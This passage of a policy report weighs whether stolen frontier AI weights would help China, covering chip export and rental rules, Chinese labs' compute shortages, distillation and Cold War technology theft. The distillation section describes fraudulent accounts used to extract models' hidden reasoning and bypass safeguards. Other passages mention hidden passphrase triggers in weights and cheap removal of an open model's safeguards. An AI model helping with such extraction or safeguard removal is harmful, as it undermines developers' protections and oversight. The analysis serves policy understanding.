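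An earlier version of the bill passed the House of Representatives in 2024 as part of a larger package but stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised version, by 369 votes to 22 according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending on 4 December 2026. The bill would not ban any rentals by itself, since BIS would have to write further rules.

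Tan also sets out the case against controls on renting. China answered an expansion of US export rules in 2025 by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need, and could do so again. Data centres in Southeast Asia might switch to Chinese chips, though Chinese suppliers have few to export now. The United States can cut off access only once, so it might do better to save the threat for a crisis. But a state stealing a frontier model and preparing to use it widely may be such a crisis, and if the theft stayed secret, the US government would learn of it too late.

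### What the owner of the machines could learn

The rules decide which machines a thief could rent. A thief also has to consider what the owner of those machines would find out.

A customer who rents whole servers normally installs its own software, and the operator has no need to look inside. Tan writes that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor customers' work, partly to protect privacy, but are technically able to. Even without looking, an operator knows how many chips a customer is using, how much power they draw and how much data goes in and out. An operator can often tell training from running a chat service, because training usually keeps all the chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while a chat service's load rises and falls with its users.

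To learn more, the operator would have to copy the contents of the machines. Chips can only calculate with weights in readable form, so someone with full control of a server can usually copy them from its memory or drives. The operator, or an intelligence service that had recruited one of its engineers, would then have the stolen model too. The copy would also be evidence of the theft, because the developer could compare it with its own weights. The match would still be clear after light fine-tuning, which changes each weight very little.

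Many newer chips offer some protection. Since the H100, Nvidia's data-centre chips have had a mode for *confidential computing*, which keeps a customer's data encrypted whenever it leaves the chip's protected area. The customer's program first checks that the chip is genuine and in this mode, and only then releases the key to the weights. This would stop a curious administrator from reading them. It is less reliable against a government, because the check depends on certificates from Nvidia, an American company, and the host can open the machine and tamper with it. The host would also still see the number of chips, the power use and the traffic. Computing directly on encrypted data would remove the need to trust the chip, but it is far too slow for a frontier model.

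An intelligence service could be harmed more by exposing its queries to the model than by exposing the weights. The victim already has the model but does not know which programs the thief's agents are searching for flaws, which networks they have entered or what they have found. All of this passes through the rented machines as plain text.

The United States is also well placed to investigate, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets it collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. Tan thinks Chinese companies have mostly chosen data centres in third countries because Washington has more power to collect intelligence inside the United States. A Malaysian-owned data centre is harder to compel with a legal order, but its owner now needs Washington's permission for its next shipment of chips, so the owner has a strong reason to answer questions about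 a customer.

The operator can also cut the customer off, and might keep the drives. Losing access would seriously harm a business with millions of users, but a small group that kept a copy of the weights at home could set the model up elsewhere within days.

### Secret use and commercial service

A small secret project has little to gain from renting abroad. The 256 B200s that would support a cyber unit of 1,000 agents are less than a tenth of a percent of the foreign-made computing power already inside China, where the state controls the buildings and the staff. A front company could probably rent that many in Malaysia without trouble, since the chips would fall below the limit and a bill of about $12,000 a day or a little more would look like an ordinary start-up's. But the unit would risk exposure just to free up 256 chips in China. If it wanted its attacks to appear to come from another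 country, it could send them through a small rented server and keep the model in China.

A state with few chips of its own, such as North Korea, might find it easier to rent 25 to 300 good chips through a front company than to smuggle them. The November rule would not stop the rental, because it would be under the 12 million TPP limit. Sanctions already forbid the deal, so preventing it would depend on whether the data centre recognised the front company as a front.

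A large commercial service, by contrast, would benefit from renting, because it needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which China would find hard to spare at home. But contracts of that size now need a licence, and American officials could ask an applicant which model it meant to run. The theft would be hard to keep secret, because thousands of people would work on the service and the model's original developer could test it for a hidden passphrase, as Banerjee suggested. A company such as ByteDance or Alibaba would also risk its business outside China. Such companies therefore seem unlikely to put a copy of the stolen weights in a foreign data centre.

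Rented chips could still help such a company indirectly. It could keep the stolen model at home, use it to generate training data, and train a new model abroad on that data. A trillion tokens take up about four terabytes, a twentieth of the capacity of one of the drives the engineers carried to Kuala Lumpur. The foreign operator would see only text and new weights that would not match the stolen ones. Before November, a contract like Tencent's would have been large enough for the training run. A company would now need a licence for such a contract, and could not easily divide the run among small, unconnected data centres.

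China could also move ordinary work abroad to free chips at home for the stolen model. Running a million agents on a demanding model could take up two-fifths of the foreign-made chips in China. The companies that had been using those chips could serve some of their users from chips rented abroad, without any stolen weights leaving China. If BIS refuses most licences after February, Chinese companies would have to bring home some of the work that now occupies about a million rented H100-equivalents, and that work would compete with the stolen model for chips.

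## Chinese laboratories with strong models and too few chips

Chinese AI companies already have the weights of the near-frontier models they trained, such as DeepSeek's V4, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Each company also has the code, training data and engineers behind its model, which a thief would lack. If such a company cannot serve everyone who wants to use its model, lack of access to the weights cannot be the reason. Several Chinese companies could not meet demand in 2025 and 2026, and most of them blamed a shortage of computing power.

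### Companies that ran short

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and ran short of servers within weeks. By 6 February it had stopped selling credit for its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* (2025). Engadget's *DeepSeek limits model access due to overwhelming server demand* quotes the notice in which the company blamed "current server resource constraints" and said customers could still spend their existing credit. The Japan Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek resumed sales after nearly three weeks but warned that capacity would stay tight in the daytime.

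That episode is weak evidence about export controls. At the end of the month, DeepSeek's whole service ran on about 1,800 H800s, while Chinese companies had bought more than 100,000 of these chips. DeepSeek was a small company that had suddenly become famous and needed time to find more servers.

The shortage at the launch of V4 in April 2026 is better evidence, because DeepSeek predicted it. The South China Morning Post reported that the company expected throughput problems until the second half of the year, when Huawei would ship its Ascend 950PR systems in volume. DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for V4 Pro as for the smaller V4 Flash, which it attributed to "constraints in high-end compute capacity" (Geo News, 2026). It had had 15 months since R1 to find chips. But in May it made a 75% cut in V4 Pro's price permanent, which is unexpected from a company short of chips because a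 lower price would normally attract more users.

Moonshot released K3 in mid-July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers on 19 July. In a statement carried in ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026), it said that two days of demand had nearly reached its capacity. It kept serving existing subscribers and promised to reopen in batches as it added chips. Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the top American models, according to Shen's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (2026). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that Moonshot did not have enough chips for the surge, but thought the main reason was probably that the company had not foreseen how popular K3 would be.

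Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, had similar trouble with GLM-5 in February 2026. It advertised for outside companies to supply computing power (CnTechPost, *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand*, 2026). It also apologised to subscribers for a slow launch. Traffic had exceeded its expectations, so it gave customers on the most expensive plan full access first, while others waited or faced possible limits at busy hours (KrASIA, *Z.ai apologizes for GLM rollout*). Zhipu also limited the number of new coding subscriptions for part of the year, and lifted the limit on 31 July after expanding its infrastructure (吕, *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅*, 2026).

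Alibaba, which is far larger, also cut back. Its cloud division stopped selling its cheapest coding plan on 20 March and ended renewals on 13 April, according to Wallstreetcn's *智谱悄悄上架天猫*, an article on why Chinese AI companies began to limit use.

### Price rises

After years of undercutting one another, Chinese developers raised prices steeply in 2026. By early August, Tencent Cloud had raised prices twice and Zhipu three times, according to Yicai's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. That is more than three times the input price and nearly four times the output price of its previous model, according to Huxiu's *Kimi刚登顶，就跟Anthropic学坏了* (2026).

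The table shows four other price increases. The DeepSeek prices come from Fortune (2026) and Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026), the Tencent prices from Wallstreetcn, and the Zhipu prices from Ma's *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions* (2026).

| Service | When | Old price | New price | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, per million output tokens | August 2026 | $0.28 | $1.32 at peak hours | 4.7 |
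| DeepSeek V4 Pro, per million input tokens repeated from earlier requests | August 2026 | 0.025 yuan | 0.3 yuan at peak hours | 12 |
| Tencent HY2.0 Instruct, per million input tokens | March 2026 | 0.8 yuan | 4.5 yuan | 5.6 |
| Zhipu coding subscription (Pro), per month | by September 2026 | 149 yuan | 538 yuan | 3.6 |

DeepSeek charges half as much outside its peak hours, which run from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time. DeepSeek (2026) presented this as a way to make scheduling more flexible. A company with idle chips in the afternoon would have little reason to push customers towards the night, so this pricing is probably a better sign of a shortage than the price increases. Even at peak hours, V4 Pro's output costs 27 yuan (about $4) per million tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5.

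Prices can also rise for reasons unrelated to chips. Moonshot was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, possibly within six months, and higher revenue would appeal to investors. Huxiu describes complaints that a new 699-yuan plan included a third less coding use than the old plan at the same price. Moonshot admitted that it had explained the change badly and promised to revise it.

Zhipu's average API price roughly doubled in the first half of 2026, while its cost per token fell 80%, according to Wallstreetcn. Rising costs therefore do not explain the price increase. Customers probably wanted more than Zhipu could supply, and they were probably also willing to pay more for a better model.

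Companies can also run short of computing power without export controls. Su pointed out that new models generally attract a rush of interest, which can strain a developer's servers. So limits on customers' use are not enough to show that the controls are working. American companies do have far more computing power to absorb a rush. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together were using more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China.

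Moonshot's size depends on money as well as chips, though. In mid-June its annualized revenue was just over $300 million, less than Anthropic spent on compute in an average week of the first half of 2026. With so little revenue, Moonshot would have had only a fraction of Anthropic's compute under any export rules. But it was not short of cash for a sudden expansion. Huxiu reports that it had raised more than $3.9 billion in total, enough to rent about 220,000 H100s for a year at $2 per chip-hour.

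### Growth despite the shortage

Zhipu is the best example of a laboratory that grew despite a chip shortage. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which bars unlicensed American exports to named companies. By the second half of 2026, customers' token use through its API had grown more than fortyfold since the start of the year, while its cost per token had fallen 80%. If chip time per token fell by a similar amount, Zhipu needed about eight times as much computing power to serve those customers.

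Zhipu got much of that computing power from Chinese-made chips. TechNode's *Zhipu's API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reported in August that the company had just put more than 50,000 of them into service, and Zhipu gives a total of roughly 100,000. If these chips are about as fast as Huawei's Ascends, 100,000 of them equal 50,000 to 76,000 H100s. That is less than a twentieth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but enough to serve many customers. Zhipu is also reported to have built a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips. If its chips use as much power as current Ascends, 100,000 of them would draw about 145 megawatts, so most of the data centre's capacity must still be empty or unfinished.

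Zhipu reopened subscriptions only after raising the price, so the shortage still cost its customers money. Its experience suggests that a Chinese company can serve a near-frontier model to millions of people on domestic chips within about half a year of getting it, but not immediately.

Chinese developers also kept improving their models. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP, which favours stricter controls, concluded that hardware limits had not stopped this progress but had "shaped it". DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had concentrated on models that needed less computing power. In the same month Fortune (2026) suggested that the controls may have led Chinese start-ups to work efficiently, which let them cut prices. K3 only partly fits that account, because it is the largest open-weight model in the world and its size is one reason Moonshot had trouble serving it.

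Some of the progress also depended on American chips. The committee cited reports that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it could not legally import. A senior Trump administration official told Reuters in February 2026 that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia. ByteDance was reportedly using about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, equivalent to 90,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, those B200s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. These cases are better evidence of how many good chips a laboratory can still get than of how it copes without them.

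### Distillation from American models

Chinese companies have also acquired some of the capability of American models without stealing weights, through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models, or other developers' models with permission. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all documented customers distilling their models covertly.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four ways a developer can use an American model to train its own. The developer can have the American model write practice problems and solutions, trick it into revealing its hidden step-by-step reasoning, use it to remove errors from training data, or have it grade the developer's model during reinforcement learning. Grading is especially useful for long tasks, such as translating a large program into another language, because only a strong model can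 tell whether the result is right.

Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The operators spread their requests over networks of accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI told the Select Committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract reasoning. In February 2026, OpenAI added that most of the covert distillation it saw appeared to come from China. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, but did not say who was responsible.

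CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the exchanges with Claude contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek trained R1 on 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples. The Claude tokens average 8 to 21 times that amount for each of the three companies, but MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developers of V4 and K3, made only about a fifth between them. Either the number of exchanges matters less than what a developer asks for, or Anthropic missed many of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's exchanges.

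As CNAS argues, distillation also saves Chinese companies computing power because American servers do the work, but the saving is small. Generating 400 billion tokens at DeepSeek's rate would take about 60,000 chip-hours, or 600,000 for a model that takes ten times as much chip time per token. Even the larger figure is under 1% of the 69 million chip-hours in a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The companies benefit more from getting tokens from a better model than their own and from skipping many of the experiments they would otherwise need to find good training data.

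### What the congressional committees concluded

The Select Committee judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had distilled American models. It recommended that Congress treat covert distillation as industrial espionage, and that BIS consider DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List. It also concluded that China could not field a competitive AI industry without imported chipmaking equipment and memory, foreign cloud services, and capabilities taken from American laboratories.

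In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee published a joint investigation with the Select Committee into American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The chairmen wrote in their foreword that Beijing was using "stolen intelligence to close the gap".

Neither conclusion gives the size of the effect, and CNAS explains why nobody can measure it well. An analyst would have to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that only the companies have. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science tests than on abstract puzzles, but this does not settle the question either. Programming skill may be easier to extract, or Chinese companies may put their limited resources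 into skills that customers pay for. CNAS adds that firms in such a competitive market would be making a strange mistake if they ran these campaigns and got no benefit. That is a fair reason to think that distillation works, but it does not show that most Chinese progress comes from it.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Lohn's estimate of a half-year lag is common, but the gap depends a good deal on the test. Within days of its release, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a public ranking of front-end programming. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy for the consultancy Trivium, agreed on the Trivium China Podcast that K3 came closer to the frontier, but called Chinese models "still relatively far behind the leading edge".

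In the November report, the chairmen wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer held in areas such as cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's September test, which found that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is close to six, and Anthropic had trained stronger models in the meantime, so the example does little to show that the lead was shorter than six months. The greater worry is that anyone can download Zhipu's model, and the chairmen estimated that removing its safeguards takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A cyber unit could therefore get roughly the best American cyber abilities of last spring without stealing a model's weights.

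Distillation alone probably cannot close the gap completely, because a company can distil only a model it can query, and then needs time to train and release its own. Meanwhile, American laboratories use stronger models that they have not released. Stealing the weights of an unreleased model would avoid that delay, which is theft's main advantage over distillation.

### Whether the leak defeated the controls

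Critics of chip controls can point out that Chinese companies were supposed to fall behind but did not fall far behind. Distillation helped them, and no rule on chips could have prevented it. If the controls were meant to keep China from having any model about as good as American models from a few months earlier, they failed.

But distilling American models did not give the companies enough compute to serve their own. Anthropic named both DeepSeek and Moonshot as distillers, and both ran short of compute in 2026. DeepSeek could not offer V4 Pro cheaply at busy hours, and Moonshot turned away paying customers within days of launching K3. Both developers published their models' weights, so American cloud companies can run the same models on newer chips, and compute limits them less than it limits the developers.

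The evidence that chip shortages hold back Chinese laboratories is stronger for serving models than for improving them. Outsiders can see when a company closes subscriptions, but not which experiments it skipped for lack of chips. Laboratories can also shift chips between the two uses, so a company that turns away customers may be protecting its research. If chip controls slow improvement as intended, the effect would show up mainly as a persistent lag, and estimates of that lag are too rough to show whether it has grown or shrunk.

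Moonshot has to rent chips at a price that subscriptions can cover, and it competes for them with Alibaba and ByteDance. A government that stole a model could take chips from other users, and it would not have to serve customers in Europe or keep prices low. But the strongest unreleased American models may need much more computation per token than V4 or K3, and the government's engineers would know them less well. A small state programme would therefore probably have less difficulty than the shortages at Chinese companies suggest, and a national service built on a stolen American model would probably have more.

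China's security services are already using the country's own models without waiting for better chips. CNAS reports that they have adopted models from DeepSeek and other developers for military modernisation and mass surveillance. A People's Liberation Army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese company on a system that runs on DeepSeek.

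## Stolen designs and industrial capacity in earlier technology races

Chinese laboratories with strong models of their own still ran short of chips in 2026. States that stole designs for weapons and computers during the Cold War had a similar problem, because they lacked the factories and materials to make them. Historians estimate that the best-documented theft, that of the American atomic bomb design, saved between six months and about three years.

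### The Soviet atomic bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, spied for the Soviet Union. In June 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb, including its components and main dimensions. The bomb used shaped explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction started. The Soviets also had other sources. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's notes on a history of the hydrogen bomb, cites a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of secret reports, most of them American, in the safes of the Soviet secret police after the war.

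Spy reports could not supply plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. A reactor makes it from uranium, and a chemical plant then separates it out. When Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, the Soviet Union had no reactor and very little uranium. A review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books dates the start of the first Soviet experimental reactor to December 1946, almost exactly four years after the first American one. It dates the start of the reactor that made the bomb's plutonium to June 1948, 34 months into the crash programme, and the bomb test to 29 August 1949, after 48 months.

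The supply of uranium determined much of this timetable. The plutonium reactor needed about 150 tonnes of uranium metal, but the ore that the main Soviet mining combine processed in 1947 was enough for only about 25 tonnes. Most of the first load came from stocks that Soviet teams had found in Germany in 1945 and from mines in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany. By the Soviets' own account, the uranium they took from Germany saved them at least a year.

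The United States and Britain had tried to prevent this by setting up a joint agency that bought up high-grade ore around the world from 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, told the Senate that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if it worked in complete secrecy, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. In public, Groves based this estimate on the war-damaged Soviet economy and a low opinion of Soviet engineers. Many of the project's scientists knew their Soviet colleagues and rated them much more highly. The Soviet government made up for poor ore and weak industry with labour. The CIA estimated in 1950 that up to 460,000 people were working on the bomb, and many of them were prisoners.

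The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov thought that spying had saved the bomb project one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years. Carnegie Corporation's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, says that without any intelligence the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two to three years later than it did. The project took four years, so these estimates imply that the theft shortened it by between a tenth and two-fifths.

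The people who gave evidence on how much espionage helped the Soviet bomb project had reputations to protect. In the 1990s, former intelligence officers said their information had made the bomb possible, and the scientists responded by publishing records of their own work. Igor Kurchatov, who led the scientific programme, is a better witness because he gave his view at the time. He wrote that espionage had let the project bypass "many very labor-intensive phases". Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, later said that his team had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. The two accounts are consistent. The reports told the Soviet scientists which methods to pursue, but the scientists had to check Fuchs's description because they could not be sure it was reliable. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected for years that the material was a trick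 to make the Soviet Union waste money.

A stolen design also saves time only while design is the slowest part of the work. Once the project was waiting for plutonium, better plans could not have made the test happen sooner.

### A bomber and a computer

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japan, and the Soviet government kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev's design bureau to copy the aircraft. The team took one apart and measured every piece. Soviet mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses, so the engineers had to recalculate much of the structure for slightly different sheets. They also used Soviet engines and guns. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, nearly two years after the order.

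Boeing had also taken about two years from the order for its prototypes to the first flight, in 1942, so the Soviet engineers were no faster than the original designers even with complete aircraft to copy. Copying did let them avoid Boeing's failures, and it allowed an industry that had never built anything so complicated to produce about 850 Tu-4s. By the time the Tu-4 was in service, Boeing was flying a jet bomber.

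The Soviet Union and its allies chose to copy IBM's System/360 computers, announced in 1964, because a great deal of software already ran on them. Soviet programmers could adapt IBM's operating system quickly, but building the machines took much longer. The first copies reached customers around 1972, two years after IBM had announced the next generation. Glitz and Meyersson (2017) report in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* that East German engineers had acquired and taken apart more than a dozen Western computers by 1970. In 1973, an East German company was making 80 to 100 computers a year.

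Copying stolen designs also failed with memory chips in the 1980s. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, an East German optics and electronics company, asked the Stasi, the country's secret police, for documents and samples of a one-megabit chip. Agents delivered several sets of material in 1988. East Germany presented its first samples that September but never mass-produced the chip, while Japanese companies were already selling such chips in large numbers. An engineer can open a chip and photograph its layers, but the pictures do not show the temperatures, timings and purity that a factory needs to make it reliably. Kristie Macrakis, a historian of the Stasi quoted by the security news site OODA Loop, said that East German espionage reached its limits with advanced computing.

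### Pakistan's centrifuges

Pakistan had stolen designs for uranium centrifuges but too little industry to build them alone, so it bought many of the parts it could not make. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, which moves the heavier atoms towards the wall and leaves more of the lighter ones needed for a bomb near the centre. From 1972 to 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch contractor of URENCO, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and knew which companies supplied the parts.

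Pakistan could not make many of those parts, so its agents ordered hardened steel tubes, vacuum valves and electrical equipment to control the machines' speed from Europe. Export rules at the time covered complete centrifuges much more thoroughly than components. Pakistan enriched its first small amounts of uranium in 1978 and was producing weapon-grade material by the early 1980s.

This worked because a weapons programme needs far less enrichment than a nuclear power industry. Producing 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, enough for a bomb, takes about 5,000 separative work units, the unit engineers use to measure enrichment. An early Pakistani centrifuge did one or two units a year, so 2,500 to 5,000 machines could supply one bomb a year. Fuelling one large nuclear power station takes about 100,000 units a year, or 50,000 to 100,000 of the same machines. Pakistan could therefore buy enough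 parts for a weapons programme through front companies, but that trade would not have given it a nuclear power industry.

### What plans leave out

Pakistan also had a bomb design. American officials have said that China gave it the plans of a warhead that China had tested successfully. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, cites news reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis thinks China's help hardly sped up the programme, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build the device.

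They lacked *tacit knowledge*. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the usual distinction between tacit knowledge and explicit knowledge, which people can write down, copy and send. Nobody has put tacit knowledge into words, and perhaps nobody can, so it passes mainly between people who work together.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) argued that building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers and compared the histories of the nuclear programmes. At the start of the American project, physicists expected the design to be easy. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years after the laboratory was first planned, it had a technical staff of about 3,000, and most of the difficulties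 had been in engineering.

British scientists had even better access than Soviet ones, since more than twenty of them had worked at Los Alamos. When Britain began work on its own bomb in 1947, they could list the components and explain the principles. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. The explosive blocks shrank unevenly as they cooled, and the team filled the gaps with plastic adhesive tape.

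MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, a book that includes a version of the study, gives approximate dates for each programme.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Help from an earlier design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Fuchs's description |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
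| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Shredded Soviet notes on implosion |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Not known |

Every later nuclear weapons programme in the table took longer than the first, even when it had the design. MacKenzie and Spinardi see this as a sign that each country had to rediscover much of the skill for itself. But each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and they admit that the dates cannot separate the two tasks. The time needed to produce the material could therefore explain most of the pattern.

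Two cases separate them better: Pakistan, if the reports are right that it received both a design and uranium, and Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952. Livermore's staff could read Los Alamos's documents and use American plutonium and uranium, yet the laboratory's first two bombs failed in 1953. Livermore had deliberately tried a new kind of design, so the failures are better evidence of how hard it is to invent a bomb than of how hard it is to copy one. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a determined state but does not stop it.

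Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that imitation has become harder since the early twentieth century, disputing the common assumption that latecomers can easily catch up by using the leaders' discoveries. Imperial Germany built battleships that rivalled Britain's *Dreadnought*, while China was still struggling to match American fighter aircraft a century later. In an article for War on the Rocks, they explain that small defects anywhere in a modern aircraft can ruin it. At 5.9 defects per thousand lines of software, a rate they call relatively low, each million lines would contain 5,900 defects to find and fix.

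Chinese jet engines fit this argument well. Turbine blades work in gas hotter than their own melting point, and they survive because manufacturers cast each one as a single crystal of metal with fine cooling channels inside. A stolen drawing or a purchased engine shows the shape and the alloy, but not how to cast thousands of good blades in a row. China began work on its WS-10 fighter engine in the 1980s, had foreign engines to study, and also kept spying. In 2021 an American jury convicted a Chinese intelligence officer of trying to steal General Electric's fan-blade technology.

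The WS-10 engine entered service around 2010 on a fighter with two engines. The single-engined J-10 mostly flew with Russian engines until about 2020. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) suggests this order matters because even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for an aircraft with only one.

China did eventually learn to make advanced weapons, but it took more than thirty years. In 2014 testimony included in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, an expert attributed the improvement in Chinese weapons to better domestic manufacturing combined with foreign technology, some of it stolen. Stolen technology became more useful as Chinese manufacturing improved.

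### What industrial espionage was worth to East Germany

Most evidence about stolen technology comes from single cases, which historians tend to choose because they are dramatic. Glitz and Meyersson instead used the Stasi's own database of scientific and technical information from the West, which lists the date, source and keywords for 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989.

They used the keywords to match items to 16 industries, then compared how fast each industry closed its productivity gap with West Germany in the three years after the information arrived. They measured total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and equipment, and adjusted for the initial gap and for differences in patenting.

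The Stasi might have sent its agents to industries that were about to improve anyway. To check this, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only the information they would have expected from informants already in place in 1970, and the estimated effect was somewhat larger. They also tested whether the Stasi's information predicted changes in the productivity gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries. It generally did not, which makes it less likely that they were just measuring West Germany's own progress.

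*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without East Germany's industrial espionage. The paper's 2017 version implies that East German industry was about 35% as productive as West German industry in 1989, and a 13.3% reduction would have left it at about 30%. In electronics, the main target, the 2017 estimates imply that espionage raised productivity from about 15% of the West German level to about 19%. By these estimates, twenty years of spying raised East German productivity but left most of the gap with West Germany.

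The gains were very uneven. The Stasi gave its top mark to only 2.8% of the items it graded, and these had by far the largest estimated effect. The great majority were graded average or valuable and had no measurable effect. Espionage also helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West. The estimated effect of the same amount of information was about twelve times as large in the quarter of industries with the smallest gaps as in the quarter with the widest, where it was too small to distinguish from zero.

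East German industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents. Meyersson, quoted by OODA Loop, calls espionage "a way to keep up" but not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

These estimates depend on statistics from a planned economy, and keyword matching could not assign an industry to almost a fifth of the items. But they suggest that a frontier model's weights could be worth more to China than most stolen material was to East Germany, because the weights would be among the few very valuable items and Chinese laboratories are close to the frontier. The fall in patents also suggests a drawback, since a government that can steal the best model may put less money and fewer chips into training its own.

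### Weights compared with blueprints

A thief who copies a model's weights gets a finished product and can make more exact copies at almost no cost. The Soviet Union also had finished B-29s, but Tupolev's factories had to build every further aircraft. MacKenzie and Spinardi contrast tacit knowledge with books and computer programs, which are far easier to copy than to write. Model weights are like computer programs in this respect.

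A thief with a few dozen chips can also test stolen weights the same day by running the model. Soviet scientists could not be certain that Fuchs's design worked until they exploded their own bomb four years later. Tests could still miss a hidden trigger in the model, so the thief might suspect sabotage, much as Beria suspected that the stolen bomb intelligence was disinformation.

Running a stolen model well takes know-how, but engineers have already turned much of it into software that anyone can download. Dennis describes the same change with PCR, a method of copying DNA, for which each laboratory at first depended on one technician with "golden hands" and later could buy a machine. Getting a stolen model to run well on unfamiliar chips might therefore take a few months, rather than the years that the Soviet, British and Pakistani bomb programmes took.

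The historical cases are a better guide to training a successor to a stolen model than to running the model itself. To train a successor, a thief has to recreate the know-how that the weights leave out, as the British had to work out how to cast plutonium.

Chinese laboratories start from a much stronger position than most of the copiers did. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and weapons software for its bomb programme in the 1980s, and MacKenzie reports that its main weakness was a lack of skilled people. China has engineers who have trained models only about half a year behind the best. They are more like scientists in a country that already had an atomic bomb and wanted a hydrogen bomb. The United States took seven years over that step, the Soviet Union four, Britain five and China three. (France took eight.)

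Some tacit knowledge is also becoming explicit. Stolen designs for a lithography machine leave out the engineers' experience of keeping it running, but Lohn also pointed out that companies are now writing such knowledge down so that AI agents can use it. A thief can copy those files. AI laboratories rely on agents more than almost anyone, and their agents' instructions, code and records of past experiments may hold much of the kind of knowledge that Los Alamos's staff never wrote down. Ten thousand pages of text, as much as the Soviet physicist found in the safes, take up only about 30 megabytes, so limits on data flow that would slow the theft of a two-terabyte model would hardly delay the theft of these files.

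A stolen model might also supply some of the missing knowledge. An engineer whose castings kept cracking could not put questions to Fuchs's description, but a frontier model can help engineers with faults in a training program, and its training data may have included its developer's own research. It is uncertain how much information about the developer's methods the model would contain, and engineers would still need chips to test its suggestions.

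### Chips compared with uranium

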